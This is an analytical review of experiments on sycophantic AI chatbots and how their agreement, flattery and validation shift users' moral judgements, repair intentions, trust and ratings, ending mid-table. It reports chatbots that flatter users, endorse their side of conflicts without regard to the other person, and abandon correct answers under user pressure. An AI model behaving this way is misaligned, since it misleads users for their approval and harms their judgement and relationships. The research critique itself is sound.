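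The two replies also differed in their arguments, not only their verdicts. GPT-4o wrote the agreeing replies itself. The researchers then had it rewrite those replies to disapprove, using the arguments of Reddit commenters who had blamed the poster. The disapproving reply about the pregnancy said that the poster could have told his parents privately at another time, and that the decision to announce was also his wife's. Participants who hadn't thought of these points may have changed their minds because of them. The experiment shows that an agreeing reply led people to a different conclusion than a well-argued disapproving one, but it is unclear how much of the difference came from the agreement and how much from the missing arguments.

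### Study 3: real conflicts

Study 3 replaced the imagined dilemma with a conflict from the participant's own life. The researchers showed people four short examples of disputes and asked whether they had experienced anything "very similar". The disputes were about going to an ex's art show without telling a partner, leaving a sibling out of a small party, telling a friend's crush about the friend's feelings, and talking too much about a new relationship while a friend was going through a breakup. About half of the 1,713 people who signed up had no close match and had to leave. The final sample was 800.

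Participants discussed their conflict for eight turns with a version of GPT-4o. The agreeing version had hidden instructions to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other version had hidden instructions to treat them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Both had to stay polite and empathic, and could suggest an apology or any other step only if the user asked about it. Participants could argue back or change direction at any point. Afterwards they answered the same kinds of questions as in study 2a, this time about themselves.

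| Difference between agreeing and disapproving AI, in scale points (95% interval) | Study 2a, neutral style | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Self-rated rightness | +2.07 (1.75 to 2.39) | +1.03 (0.81 to 1.26) |
| Repair intention | −1.34 (−1.65 to −1.03) | −0.49 (−0.75 to −0.22) |
| Quality of the replies | +0.64 (0.30 to 0.97) | +0.46 (0.27 to 0.66) |
| Performance trust | +0.47 (0.14 to 0.79) | +0.43 (0.23 to 0.62) |
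| Moral trust | +0.61 (0.23 to 0.98) | +0.45 (0.22 to 0.68) |
| Intention to use the AI again | +0.83 (0.42 to 1.23) | +0.61 (0.33 to 0.88) |

All of these differences are statistically significant after correcting for testing several outcomes. Study 3 had about 400 people in each group, enough to reliably detect a difference of 0.2 standard deviations. The 1997 flattery experiment could reliably detect only much larger differences.

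Cheng and colleagues report that in study 3, people who talked to the agreeing assistant rated their own rightness 25% higher than people who talked to the disapproving one. The agreeing group averaged a little over 5 and the disapproving group a little over 4, the midpoint of the scale, a difference of 1.04 points. The percentage depends on how the scale is numbered. If the same seven answers were numbered from 0 to 6, the same gap would be about 33%. It is clearer to say that the groups differed by about one step out of a possible six.

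A rough conversion from the reported intervals puts the difference in rightness at about 0.6 standard deviations, which means the average person in the agreeing group scored higher on rightness than nearly three quarters of the disapproving group. The difference in repair intention is about 0.26. The differences in quality, both kinds of trust and intention to return are all roughly 0.3, close to the second-hand figure of 0.31 for flattery between people.

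The effect on rightness is half as large as in study 2a, and the effect on repair is little more than a third as large. People presumably hold firmer views about their own quarrels, including whether they owe anyone an apology. They could also tell the assistant things that the Reddit paragraphs left out. Even so, a shift of one full point on the scale after a single conversation with a chatbot is large for an event that participants had lived through and probably already thought about.

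In both studies, people's intention to repair the relationship changed less than their belief that they were right, perhaps because some people apologize just to keep the peace. If so, an assistant that wrongly reassures people harms their relationships less than we would expect from the change in that belief.

### Trust in an assistant that agrees

Praise made people suspicious of the computer's feedback in the trivia experiments, but agreement didn't have that effect here. Participants rated the agreeing assistant higher on both capability and integrity, by nearly the same amount, so on average they didn't see it as a clever assistant that would side with anyone.

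Participants did not find the agreeing assistant noticeably less objective than the disapproving one. In their written reflections, 7% of those with the agreeing assistant and 8% of those with the disapproving one described the AI as fair, neutral or unbiased, a difference well within chance. This measure is crude because it only counts people who raised the subject themselves. But the result is plausible, since each participant saw only one assistant, and someone told she was right has no obvious reason to suspect that an assistant with different instructions would have told her she was wrong.

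The trust figures in the table above apply to the neutral style in Study 2a, but in the friendly style the advantage of agreement nearly disappears. The full regression in Cheng and colleagues' preprint puts it at 0.26 points for intention to return, 0.22 for quality, 0.09 for performance trust and −0.02 for moral trust. A friendly reply that told people they were wrong seemed to them as honest as one that told them they were right. After the correction for multiple tests, tone made a reliable difference only to moral trust. The article gives that difference as −0.57, while the preprint's table gives −0.63 for moral trust and −0.57 for intention to return, so one of them probably contains an error.

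Meng's letter raises the related concern that less sycophantic systems might seem less empathic and attract fewer users. Study 2a suggests that a kind tone could reduce this problem. In Study 3, however, both assistants had instructions to be empathic, and people still trusted the agreeing one more by nearly half a point. People may accept friendly disapproval more easily in one paragraph about an imaginary quarrel than over eight turns about a real one.

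### The letters and the missing other person

Most of the evidence consists of ratings, but Cheng and colleagues also analyzed letters that participants wrote to the other person in the dispute. After a disapproving reply, 75% of the letters contained an apology or an admission of fault, compared with 50% after an agreeing one. They call this an exploratory behavioral measure, and it is closer to an actual apology than a rating is.

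The letters appear to come from the imagined dilemmas, since the procedure for the live chats doesn't include one. If so, participants wrote to a character in a story and never sent anything, so the letters are only indirect evidence of how people act in real conflicts. The instructions also asked them to explain in the letter "why you are in the right or in the wrong". Someone who has just read that they were in the wrong, and believes it, can hardly do that without admitting fault. The letters may therefore measure much the same thing as the rightness rating. They do show that half of the people whom the AI had reassured still apologized or admitted fault.

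The researchers also looked for an explanation in the live conversations by having GPT-4o label whether each of the assistant's messages mentioned another person and whether it considered that person's point of view. The agreeing assistant mentioned other people less often than the disapproving one. It considered their point of view in fewer than 10% of its messages at every stage of the conversation, while the disapproving assistant did so much more often. Two experts who labeled a sample of the messages mostly agreed with GPT-4o's labels.

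Cheng and colleagues suggest that agreement makes people focus more narrowly on themselves, which leaves them less inclined to repair the relationship. This fits earlier research they cite on self-focused thinking. If they are right, a chatbot could do harm without saying anything false, by leaving out the other person. A user whose sister felt hurt at missing a party might be told eight times that small parties are reasonable, without any mention of the sister.

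But the analysis can't establish that this is how the effect works. An assistant told to find fault with someone's behavior will naturally talk about the people that behavior hurt, because hurting them is the fault. Leaving out the other person's perspective may have lowered repair intention, or the assistant's verdict may have caused both the omission and the lower intention. An experiment could test this with an assistant that sides with users and also describes how the other person probably felt. If repair intention recovered while users' ratings of their own rightness stayed high, the explanation would look much stronger.

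### An assistant that disapproves

The comparison condition is the weakest point in the design. No group in these experiments talked to an assistant that took no side, and the researchers didn't measure how right people felt before the conversation. The one-point gap in study 3 could therefore come from agreement, disapproval or both. The article says that people "became more convinced" they were in the right, but comparing two groups only after the conversation can't show that anyone's conviction rose.

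Cheng and colleagues list the missing neutral baseline among their limitations. They explain that when they tried "neutral" replies, people often took them as implicit approval. The annotators had similar trouble telling implicit affirmation from neutrality. This makes the results harder to interpret. If people take neutral replies for approval, a group given them would probably have rated itself about as right as the group given agreeing replies did, and most of the gap would then be the effect of disapproval.

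The team's stronger argument is that the agreeing assistant resembled the chatbots people actually use. They gave the participants' conversations, turn by turn, to the ordinary versions of GPT-4o and GPT-5 and counted how often these models endorsed the user. The rates were close to those of the agreeing assistant and far from those of the disapproving one. However, the ordinary models were continuing conversations that an experimental assistant had begun, and its earlier answers may have influenced them. Still, the result fits the comparison of 11 models, in which explicit objections were rare, so the agreeing assistant was probably representative of ordinary chatbots in 2025.

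The disapproving assistant in study 3 didn't resemble the chatbots people were using at the time. It was instructed to treat the user's behavior as unjustified before the user had described it, and to hold that view for all eight turns. So the study is best read as comparing roughly what people had at the time with an assistant that always finds them at fault. It shows that people's view of their own conduct depends heavily on which of the two they talk to, but not that talking to an ordinary chatbot leaves people more self-righteous than talking to a fair-minded one or spending the time alone.

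Later studies have used less extreme comparisons. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) includes an experiment in which 391 people discussed a personal situation with either a sycophantic or a neutral assistant. A neutral condition is therefore possible, even if some users read approval into it. In *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026), participants read conflict scenarios followed by replies at one of five levels of validation, including a neutral one. Using graded replies in the eight-turn conversation would show whether participants' ratings of how right they were rise steadily with agreement or drop sharply once the assistant starts to object.

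### Whether the disapproving assistant was right

Calling the effect harmful assumes that the people who felt more right were in fact less right. *In defense of social friction* (2026), the commentary that Science published with the article, says in its abstract that sycophantic AI "distorts social judgments and behaviors", a claim that requires some idea of the correct judgment. Study 2a has such a standard, because the Reddit forum had blamed the poster in all four disputes. Reddit may not be a good judge of these disputes, but the agreeing reply did lead people away from the forum's verdict.

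Study 3 has no such standard. The researchers chose its four types of conflict because they were morally ambiguous. They also had only the participant's account, and the partner who was upset about the art show might have told a different story. The agreeing assistant probably told some participants who had behaved badly that they hadn't. But the disapproving assistant probably told others who had done nothing worse than hold a small party that this was morally unacceptable, and for them agreement would have been the better answer.

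The same applies to making amends. An apology is good for a relationship when someone owes one, and often even when nobody does. But a chatbot that recommends more apologies doesn't help a person who keeps apologizing to an unreasonable partner. The study can show that the assistant's stance changes how willing people are to make amends, but neither the researchers nor the chatbot could know from one side of the story whether a particular participant should have done so.

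One defense of the article is that both assistants took their position before hearing the facts, so neither gave users any information about whether they had behaved well. Participants still moved toward whichever position they got. This is worrying even if half of them ended up nearer the truth, because people ask for advice to learn something about their situation, and this advice would have been the same whatever they had done. On this reading, study 3 is more about how easily a chatbot's confident verdict influences people than about self-righteousness, and agreement matters because it is the verdict chatbots usually give.

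### Intentions, and whose intentions

The repair score in study 3 combines three ratings: whether participants thought they *should* apologize, *should* do something to make things better, and *should* change something about themselves. These ratings are closer to a second judgment about the conflict than to a forecast of behavior, and nobody checked whether participants later apologized to anyone. The return rating has the same weakness, since participants could say they would use an assistant again without having to do so.

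All the ratings came right after the conversation. The effect might fade by the next morning, or when the other person gives their version of events. It might also grow if the user returns to the same assistant every time the quarrel flares up, which a single session can't test. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), a later study of 2,800 people, reused the eight-turn format. But it gave everyone the agreeing assistant and varied only the label above the chat, so it doesn't repeat the comparison with disapproval.

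The participants were English-speaking adults in the United States, recruited through an online panel. Cheng and colleagues say the results probably reflect American norms and may not apply where norms differ. An expert who commented for Science Media Centre Spain also wanted the work repeated with more diverse samples and in more situations. People raised to apologize for any hurt they cause, intended or not, might respond quite differently to an assistant that tells them they have nothing to apologize for. The experiments used mild conflicts to avoid distressing anyone, so they provide no direct evidence about divorces, abuse or violence.

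Within this sample, the effects were fairly uniform. When the researchers controlled for age, gender, personality, attitudes toward AI and the type of conflict, the difference in rightness in study 3 went from 1.03 to 1.08 and the difference in repair intention from −0.49 to −0.53. They conclude that almost anyone can be susceptible, not only people who are already vulnerable. The average effect doesn't depend on a particular mix of participants, but 800 people are too few to rule out moderate differences between types of user, which take a much larger sample to detect than an overall effect does. In study 2a, people with a more positive attitude toward AI showed a larger effect on rightness, but this pattern did not reappear in study 3. Study 2b varied whether participants believed a person or an AI had written the reply, and the agreeing version influenced them about equally in both cases.

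## Whether users reward agreement or penalize disagreement

People who discussed a quarrel with an agreeing assistant trusted their assistant more, and were more willing to use it again, than people whose assistant was disapproving. Cheng and colleagues compared only those two groups, so they couldn't tell whether participants rewarded the agreeing assistant for taking their side or penalized the disapproving one for finding fault with them.

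If users reward agreement, a company can raise an already agreeable chatbot's ratings by making it more agreeable. If they only penalize disagreement, more flattery won't raise its ratings, but correcting people more often will still lower them.

### How a default condition separates the two

An experimenter can split the gap by adding a group that talks to the default model:

agreeing − critical = (agreeing − default) + (default − critical).

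The difference between the agreeing and default groups estimates the bonus for agreement, and the difference between the default and critical groups estimates the penalty for disagreement. Suppose average satisfaction is 4.4 out of 5 with an agreeing chatbot and 3.7 with a critical one. Nearly all of that gap is a penalty if the default chatbot scores 4.3, but a bonus if it scores 3.8.

This method is accurate only if the default model is roughly impartial. If it already agrees with users a lot, the subtraction includes part of the bonus for agreement in the critical chatbot's penalty, so the experimenter also needs to measure how agreeable the default is.

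### Four versions of one model

In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) built four versions of an assistant, or "personas", on a single model, GPT-5.4-mini, changing only the hidden instructions. The objective persona had to put accuracy before agreement, point out flawed assumptions even when nobody asked, and hold its position unless the user gave it a real reason to change. Its tone had to be "direct and respectful, not combative". The soft-sycophantic persona had to open with agreement and then raise any concerns gently. The hard-sycophantic persona could never tell users they were wrong and had to back down whenever they objected. The default persona had no persona instructions.

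Naveed and Fain first ran the personas through published benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions.

| Benchmark result (%) | Objective | Default | Soft-sycophantic | Hard-sycophantic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validates the user | 50.1 | 78.4 | 94.3 | 94.3 |
| Accepts the user's framing | 20.3 | 50.5 | 58.8 | 71.6 |
| Clears both sides of the same conflict | 19.4 | 24.6 | 40.7 | 62.7 |
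| Correct answers after repeated pressure | 81.9 | 59.6 | 44.7 | 8.7 |
| Correct answers without pressure | 53.0 | 54.3 | 53.6 | 53.6 |

In the conflicts row, each persona read the same dispute as told by each party, and the figure is how often it told both that they were not to blame. In the pressure row, the persona answered a question and then faced a simulated user who kept arguing for a wrong or alternative answer. The questions in the last row came from a different test of general knowledge, in which no user expressed a view. All four personas did about equally well on that test, so the instructions had not reduced any persona's general knowledge, and the hard-sycophantic persona was giving up correct answers when a user objected.

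The default was nearly two thirds of the way from the objective persona to the hard-sycophantic one in validating users, but less than a third of the way in giving way under pressure. When a user said "I really like" a piece of writing or mathematical work, the default gave it more favorable feedback in about 95% of the comparisons that weren't ties, slightly more often than either sycophantic persona did. So the default was close to the maximum for warmth, though not for giving up correct answers. Someone who chats with it for a few minutes about plastic bags will mostly notice the warmth.

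### Ratings after a policy discussion

Naveed and Fain then had 200 people in the United States discuss three proposals with an assistant, which kept the same persona for each person throughout. The proposals were that social media companies should moderate content more strongly, that a four-day workweek should become the standard, and that governments should ban single-use plastics. Discussions could run to seven exchanges but averaged 3.4. Afterwards, participants rated on five-point scales how respectfully the assistant had treated their viewpoint, how much they trusted its information and reasoning, and how satisfied they were with the conversation.

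| Difference from the default, in scale points (95% interval) | Respect | Satisfaction | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | −0.78 (−1.03 to −0.53) | −0.64 (−0.90 to −0.39) | −0.52 (−0.78 to −0.25) |
| Soft-sycophantic | −0.07 | −0.17 | no significant difference |
| Hard-sycophantic | +0.03 | −0.12 | no significant difference |

Subtracting one published difference from another shows that the sycophantic personas gained almost no bonus over the default. The hard-sycophantic persona scored 0.81 points higher than the objective one on respect, but 0.78 of that gap came from the objective persona scoring below the default. On satisfaction, both sycophantic personas scored slightly below the default, though the difference was not reliable.

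The penalty was moderate in absolute terms, as users still rated the objective persona positively on average. Before statistical adjustment, its mean scores were 3.66 for respect, 3.76 for satisfaction and 3.73 for trust, on scales where 3 is neutral and 4 means "agree".

The five-point scale also made a penalty for less flattery much easier to detect than a reward for more, because the default already averaged 4.41 for satisfaction and 4.26 for trust. A more flattering persona could have gained at most about 0.6 points on satisfaction, while a less flattering one could have lost more than three. Many participants had presumably given the default a 5 already and couldn't have rated anything higher.

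Naveed and Fain call their result an accuracy-approval gap, because the persona that best held on to correct answers got the lowest ratings. But they measured accuracy on benchmarks and approval in discussions that had no correct answers, so participants who rated the objective persona poorly hadn't seen it defend a fact that the default would have abandoned. Naveed and Fain acknowledge this and don't claim that people knowingly preferred wrong answers. If the objective persona had told the bakery owner that her money would run out in August, she might have been annoyed at first but grateful by September. Naveed and Fain also can't tell whether participants objected to the disagreement or to how the persona expressed it, since it was instructed to be brief and skip unnecessary praise as well as to push back.

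### Opinions, confidence and emails

Participants changed their opinion rating in about 37% of the discussions, and the share barely varied between personas, from 35.7% to 38.9%. This null result covers only how often people changed their minds, because the direction of change did differ. People who talked to the objective persona moved 0.36 points further toward disagreeing with the proposal than those who talked to the default. This may be because all three proposals called for a new measure, and an assistant told to look for flaws mostly found them in the measure.

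Average confidence rose by 0.38 points on a five-point scale, with no reliable difference between personas. But confidence fell in 13.9% of discussions with the objective persona (roughly 20 of 150) and 3.6% of those with the default (roughly 5 of 150). The estimated odds of a drop were about five times higher with the objective persona, though the interval was wide (1.9 to 13.6).

Disagreement alone doesn't fully explain these results, because confidence also fell in 9.7% of discussions with the hard-sycophantic persona, which was instructed never to contradict anyone. The default's figure may have been unusually low by chance, since the overall comparison narrowly missed significance (p = 0.056) after Naveed and Fain corrected for the number of outcomes they had tested. A drop in confidence also isn't necessarily bad, because someone who has just heard a good counterargument ought to be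 less sure.

A larger experiment also found that social sycophancy was related to how people experienced a conversation, but not to whether their opinions changed. *The AI's Poker Face* (Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues, 2026) randomized 616 people in Britain, most of whom had a spoken conversation with GPT-4o about whether feminism has gone too far or not far enough. Versions of the model instructed to hold one of these positions moved people toward it. However, nearly every conversation was sycophantic by the study's criteria, which left few others for comparison, so a modest link between sycophancy and opinion change would have been hard to find.

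In Naveed and Fain's second study, 198 other people wrote two emails, one to a shop that had sent the wrong headphones and one to a property manager about noisy neighbors. For each, they wrote a first draft alone, got feedback from their persona at least twice, and revised the email themselves. The assistant had instructions not to write any of it for them. A separate model, GPT-5.6 Sol, graded the drafts from 0 to 5 without being told which persona had helped or whether a draft was the first or final version.

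The emails improved by about 0.3 points on average, and no persona's users did reliably better than the others. People who worked with the objective persona added about 15 words, compared with 7 to 9 for the others, but their grades were no higher. The interval for the objective persona's advantage over the default runs from −0.13 to +0.18. That rules out a large advantage, but 0.18 would still be more than half of the average improvement. The task was also easy for this group, since 64% described their English as advanced. Naveed and Fain report no ratings of the assistant for the email study, so it's unknown whether users penalize criticism they asked for.

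### How much 50 people per persona can show

Each persona in the opinion study had about 50 users. Under the power formula used for the 1997 flattery experiment, the smallest difference that two groups of 50 can reliably detect is 0.56 standard deviations. Naveed and Fain corrected for making six pairwise comparisons per outcome, which raises that threshold to as much as 0.7. The penalties they found were larger than this.

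An experiment with 50 people per group would probably miss a bonus for extra sycophancy. In Cheng and colleagues' live chats, the agreeing assistant's advantages in trust and quality were roughly 0.3 standard deviations, even though it was compared with an openly disapproving assistant. An experiment with 50 people per group would miss an effect of that size about two times in three, and more often after correction for multiple comparisons. If the estimated differences between the default and sycophantic personas are about as precise as the published ones, a true bonus of more than 0.15 points on satisfaction is unlikely, but one of nearly 0.3 points on respect remains possible. We can fairly conclude that extra sycophancy brought no large bonus in this setting.

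### A default that already agrees

The study's other limit is that its default already favored agreement. On a benchmark of questions about language research in which the user first states a view, the default sided with the user 71.7% of the time, where 50% would be neutral. The objective persona did so 54.8% of the time and the hard-sycophantic one 89.5%. The study therefore tests whether people want more agreement than they usually get, not whether they like agreement.

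Batista and Griffiths (2026) also found, in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, that an unmodified chatbot can behave much like a sycophantic one. They asked 557 people to work out the rule behind the numbers 2, 4, 6 (all three had to be even) while a chatbot supplied further examples. Only 5.9% of people using unmodified GPT-5.1 found the rule, compared with 8.4% when the chatbot was instructed to supply examples that fitted the user's guess and 29.5% when the examples came from a random list. An experimenter who compared only the first two versions would have concluded that confirming users' guesses does no harm.

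*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* tests whether people like agreement by comparing a sycophantic AI with a neutral one that neither agrees nor objects. To create the neutral version, the researchers had GPT-4o answer without any instruction about taking sides, then used a second pass to remove any remaining validating language. People who discussed a personal situation with the sycophantic version rated it higher than the neutral one for emotional support (d = 0.54) and for esteem support, meaning recognition of their strengths (d = 0.73), but no higher for practical advice. When 500 other people tried unlabeled sycophantic, neutral and challenging versions, 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who chose it mostly said that it understood them best or was easiest to talk to.

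So people do favor agreement when the alternative is an impartial assistant. Naveed and Fain could reliably have detected an advantage of about half a standard deviation or more, but they found none for their sycophantic personas over the default. The simplest explanation is that approval rises with agreeableness up to a point and then levels off, and that ordinary chatbots have reached that point. But the studies also covered different subjects, and people may want more support when they describe their own troubles than when they debate a four-day week.

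The neutral version may also not have been a true baseline, because people used to ordinary chatbots may read its restraint as disapproval. The apparent bonus for agreement would then partly be a penalty for withholding agreement. The default version is a better baseline for predicting how users will react to a change in the product they use, because it reflects what they have come to expect.

### Factual questions

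In an earlier experiment, people trusted a chatbot less when it agreed with them more than usual. Carro (2024), in *Flattering to Deceive*, asked 100 people three factual questions, such as the month in which Napoleon died. Participants guessed, consulted a chatbot and then gave a final answer, though consulting it was optional after the first question. Half of them used ordinary ChatGPT, and half a customized version instructed to praise and agree with everything they wrote and never correct them.

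In the ChatGPT group, 47 of 50 people (94%) used the chatbot and followed its answers on all three questions, compared with 29 of 50 (58%) in the sycophantic group. Trust in language models, measured by questionnaire before and after the task, rose in the ChatGPT group and fell in the sycophantic group. Making the chatbot more agreeable than the default model therefore reduced both reliance and trust.

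The 58% figure may even overstate how much participants still trusted the chatbot. A chatbot that always agrees confirms whatever the participant guessed, so anyone who consulted it and then kept their own answer counted as having followed it.

To find out whether people distrusted the sycophantic version because it was wrong or because it was so agreeable, Carro showed half of each group the correct answer after every question. She concludes that trust fell whether or not people saw the correct answers, but her tests only partly support this. In the sycophantic group, questionnaire scores fell significantly among those who saw the answers (p = 0.0016), but not among those who didn't (p = 0.26). This doesn't show that the two halves differed, since each had only about 25 people and Carro reports no test comparing them directly.

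The behavioral results support her better. Sixteen people in the half that saw no answers kept using and following the sycophantic chatbot throughout, which leaves 13 in the half that saw answers. If each half had 25 people, that is 64% and 52%, both far below the 94% in the ChatGPT group. Even without seeing answers, 15 of those 16 people said the chatbot was not reliable or accurate, and 12 gave its habit of agreeing with them as the reason.

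Carro notes that the chatbot's agreement was highly exaggerated, which made it unusually easy for participants to recognize. She also rejected 70 of 170 participants (41%), some for not following instructions and some because the customized chatbot had failed to behave as intended and prioritized accuracy over agreement. The second reason could apply only to the sycophantic group, so everyone left in that group had seen blatant sycophancy, and the two groups may no longer have been comparable. The experiment is good evidence that people distrust a chatbot that enthusiastically repeats their guesses back to them, but weak evidence about how they respond to the milder agreement of ordinary products.

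### Whether checkable errors explain the difference

Unlike Naveed and Fain's policy discussions, Carro's questions had right answers, so perhaps people stop rewarding agreement when they can see that it has misled them. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested something close to this in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* Participants answered questions on science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with an assistant that argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, the always-right assistant persuaded them 67% of the time and the always-wrong one 21%. Without that feedback, the always-right assistant persuaded them 38% of the time and the always-wrong one 48%. The researchers conclude that people can't tell a good adviser from a bad one unless they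 see the answers.

These assistants argued for an assigned position and often contradicted the participant, so the experiment is about errors in general, not errors of agreement. It does show that having a right answer isn't enough, because the participant also has to learn what it is. For most questions people ask a chatbot, nobody tells them the right answer a few minutes later. Jones and colleagues also found that flattery was the advisers' tactic most closely associated with success, although this is only a correlation.

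Users may not blame a sycophantic chatbot even when they notice poor results. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (Bo, Kazemitabaar et al., 2025), 24 students repaired faulty machine-learning code, once with a sycophantic chatbot and once with the same model without extra instructions. They made almost no progress with the sycophantic chatbot and recognized that their code had improved less. Yet they rated the two about equally for helpfulness, reliability and enjoyment. Only seven students described a difference related to agreeableness. Some of the others blamed themselves, including one who thought their own questions had been uninformed. With 24 students, the study could have missed a moderate difference in the ratings, but it found no sign that poor results greatly lowered students' opinion of the sycophantic chatbot.

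How users learn of an error may matter too. In an experiment with 120 people, *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust* (2026) compared corrections of a chatbot's false statements by the chatbot itself, a web page or an expert chatbot. People gave up the false belief equally well whichever source corrected it, but they rated the chatbots that corrected themselves as more trustworthy and more expert. In Carro's experiment, the participants who saw the correct answers got them from the experimenter, not from the chatbot.

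Checkable errors therefore explain at most part of the difference. They reduce reliance when someone reveals the answer and the user connects the mistake with the chatbot, which happened in half of Carro's sample but seldom in the coding study. Carro's participants who saw no answers and still distrusted the chatbot must have been reacting to something else, probably agreement so complete that it was obviously useless. A user who asks when Napoleon died learns nothing if the chatbot repeats her own guess, but a chatbot that calls her argument about plastic bags good can still seem to be contributing. Style may also matter. In *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, Sun and Wang (2025) found that agreement lowered trust when the chatbot was also complimentary and raised it when the chatbot's manner was neutral.

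## Praise and agreement as separate causes

Carro's chatbot both praised and agreed with every guess, so her participants may have distrusted it for either reason. A researcher has to vary praise and agreement separately to find out which one people respond to.

The usual method is a two-by-two design with four versions of the assistant. The assistant either keeps its position or moves to the user's, in either a complimentary or a neutral tone. For example, a chatbot that starts out cautious about the bakery plan could stay cautious or come to support it, and in either case it could call the owner's thinking brilliant or not comment on it.

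If participants are randomly divided among the four versions, the researcher can estimate the average effect of praise, the average effect of agreement, and whether one depends on the other. Statisticians call this dependence an interaction:

interaction = (effect of agreement with praise) − (effect of agreement without praise).

If the interaction between praise and agreement is zero, their effects add up. If it is large, a general claim such as "agreement raises trust" may be true only of assistants that praise the user, or only of those that don't.

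### Self-driving cars, with and without compliments

In *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, Sun and Wang used this design with 224 US adults. Each participant spent about six minutes discussing self-driving cars with one of four versions of GPT-4o. Sun and Wang chose this subject because opinions about it were fairly evenly divided in a pretest (45% positive, 40% negative).

All four versions had instructions to begin with a neutral overview of benefits and risks and then ask for the participant's opinion. The consistent versions kept presenting both sides. The adaptive versions then took the participant's side, emphasizing only benefits to supporters and only limitations and risks to skeptics. The complimentary versions were warm and used phrases such as "That's an excellent point!", while the neutral versions kept a professional style and avoided praise.

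The consistent assistant was balanced, which makes it a fairer comparison than the disapproving assistant in Cheng and colleagues' live chats. However, the adaptive assistant also supplied one-sided facts, which a chatbot doesn't need to do to validate an opinion. The neutral tone was also more formal, so the "complimentary" tone differed from it in warmth and informality as well as praise.

Sun and Wang thought trust might depend on perceived authenticity, meaning how genuine the assistant seems. Participants rated whether its responses felt artificial, whether its messages seemed insincere, and whether it was pretending in order to please users. The researchers reversed these ratings, so a higher score means the assistant seemed more authentic.

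| Perceived authenticity (1–7) | Keeps a balanced position | Moves to the user's position | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complimentary | 4.03 | 3.55 | −0.48 |
| Neutral | 3.71 | 4.09 | +0.38 |

Moving to the user's side made the complimentary assistant seem 0.48 points less authentic and the neutral one 0.38 points more authentic. The interaction, a difference of −0.86 points between these effects, is statistically significant (p = 0.033). Averaged over the two tones, the change was only −0.05 points, so an experiment that ignored tone would have found almost no effect.

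Participants' comments fit this pattern. One man who had talked to the neutral, adaptive version thought it "totally fine for an AI to adjust" if the user had valid arguments. Another, who had talked to the complimentary, adaptive version, wrote that with "a 'yes man', you tend not to take them seriously". Twenty-six users of that version, probably close to half, expressed skepticism.

Sun and Wang suggest that people accept a single friendly signal as sincere but start to question the motive when several arrive together. This could explain why agreement hurt the complimentary assistant, but not why the neutral assistant seemed less authentic when it stayed balanced. Perhaps a chatbot that answers every opinion with a formal list of pros and cons seems scripted.

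The evidence for the interaction is moderate. The 95% intervals, calculated from the published standard errors, run from about −1.0 to +0.1 for the drop with compliments and from about −0.2 to +0.9 for the rise without them. The two effects probably differ from each other. Neither is well established on its own, although Sun and Wang call the drop significant. They had also posed the interaction as an open question, because existing theories made conflicting predictions. If the true interaction is as large as the one they observed, a new experiment of the same size would detect it only a little more than half the time.

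It is also unclear how strongly participants noticed the compliments. They rated the complimentary assistant 4.97 and the neutral one 4.81 on a scale of how encouraging, warm and complimentary it was. The paper reports this gap as significant, but a gap this small shouldn't be significant with standard errors of 0.11, so one of the figures is probably wrong. In a pretest, the gap was 0.70. The adaptive assistant also didn't always agree with participants. In a sample conversation with a worried participant, the complimentary, adaptive version praised her point about safety and then defended the cars' safety record.

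### How flattery can help and hurt at once

*Be Friendly, Not Friends* reports in its abstract that users trusted complimentary assistants less when the assistants adapted, but it gives no average trust scores for the four versions. The effect on trust is inferred from a mediation analysis, which divides a cause's effect into separate paths through other variables.

In a University of Georgia experiment reported in *When Flattery Backfires* (Sun, Liao and Yang, 2026), 167 people got product recommendations from a brand's AI agent. The agent flattered them either a lot or a little, and represented either a luxury or a mass-market brand. More flattery made the agent seem both warmer and less authentic. Each impression helped explain participants' attitude to the brand and their intention to buy, for both types of brand.

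An invented example shows how two such paths can hide each other. A shoe shop's chatbot flatters half of its customers, who rate it 1.0 point warmer and 0.7 points more inauthentic than the other half do. Each extra point of warmth goes with a 0.4-point rise in intention to buy, and each extra point of inauthenticity with a 0.5-point fall. If flattery has no other effects, then:

- warmth path: 1.0 × 0.4 = +0.40
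- inauthenticity path: 0.7 × (−0.5) = −0.35
- total effect: 0.40 − 0.35 = +0.05

The compliments attract customers and put them off in nearly equal measure, so the difference in intention to buy is only 0.05. If the shop looks only at that figure, it will conclude that flattery does nothing. The shop could do better by keeping the warm manner and dropping the compliments that sound false.

Readers can't tell from the abstract whether flattery helped or harmed the brand overall, despite the paper's title. The experiment would also probably miss a small total effect, because with about 83 people at each level of flattery, it could reliably detect only differences of 0.43 standard deviations or more.

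Another weakness of mediation analysis is that the experimenters randomly assigned flattery, but not how warm people found the agent. Someone who already likes the brand may rate its agent as warmer and also be keener to buy, which would make warmth seem to explain more of flattery's effect than it does.

The same caution applies to the trust results for self-driving cars. Sun and Wang estimated that compliments lowered agreement's indirect effect, through authenticity, on cognitive trust (the belief that the assistant is reliable and well informed) by 0.16 points. The interval runs from −0.37 to −0.01, so the reduction is small and only just distinguishable from zero.

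Two other paths raised cognitive trust. The adaptive assistant provoked less irritation and fault-finding than the balanced one (2.09 against 2.75), which raised cognitive trust by an estimated 0.25 points but didn't raise emotional trust. The complimentary tone also gave people a stronger sense of human contact (4.10 against 3.56), which raised cognitive trust by an estimated 0.16 points. A complimentary assistant that agrees may therefore lose trust by seeming fake but gain trust in other ways. Agreement lowers trust in such an assistant through the authenticity path, but the total effect could be a smaller loss or even a gain.

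Opposing influences of this kind also appear in how observers judge sycophancy. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues, 2026), people read conversations between a chatbot and a user and rated the chatbot. The ratings formed three groups: uncritical agreement (supporting the user's view and not questioning it), obsequiousness (excessive flattery and eagerness to please), and excitement (enthusiasm for the conversation).

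| Correlation with trust in the chatbot | Study 2 (291 people) | Study 3 (295 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Uncritical agreement | −.01 | .02 |
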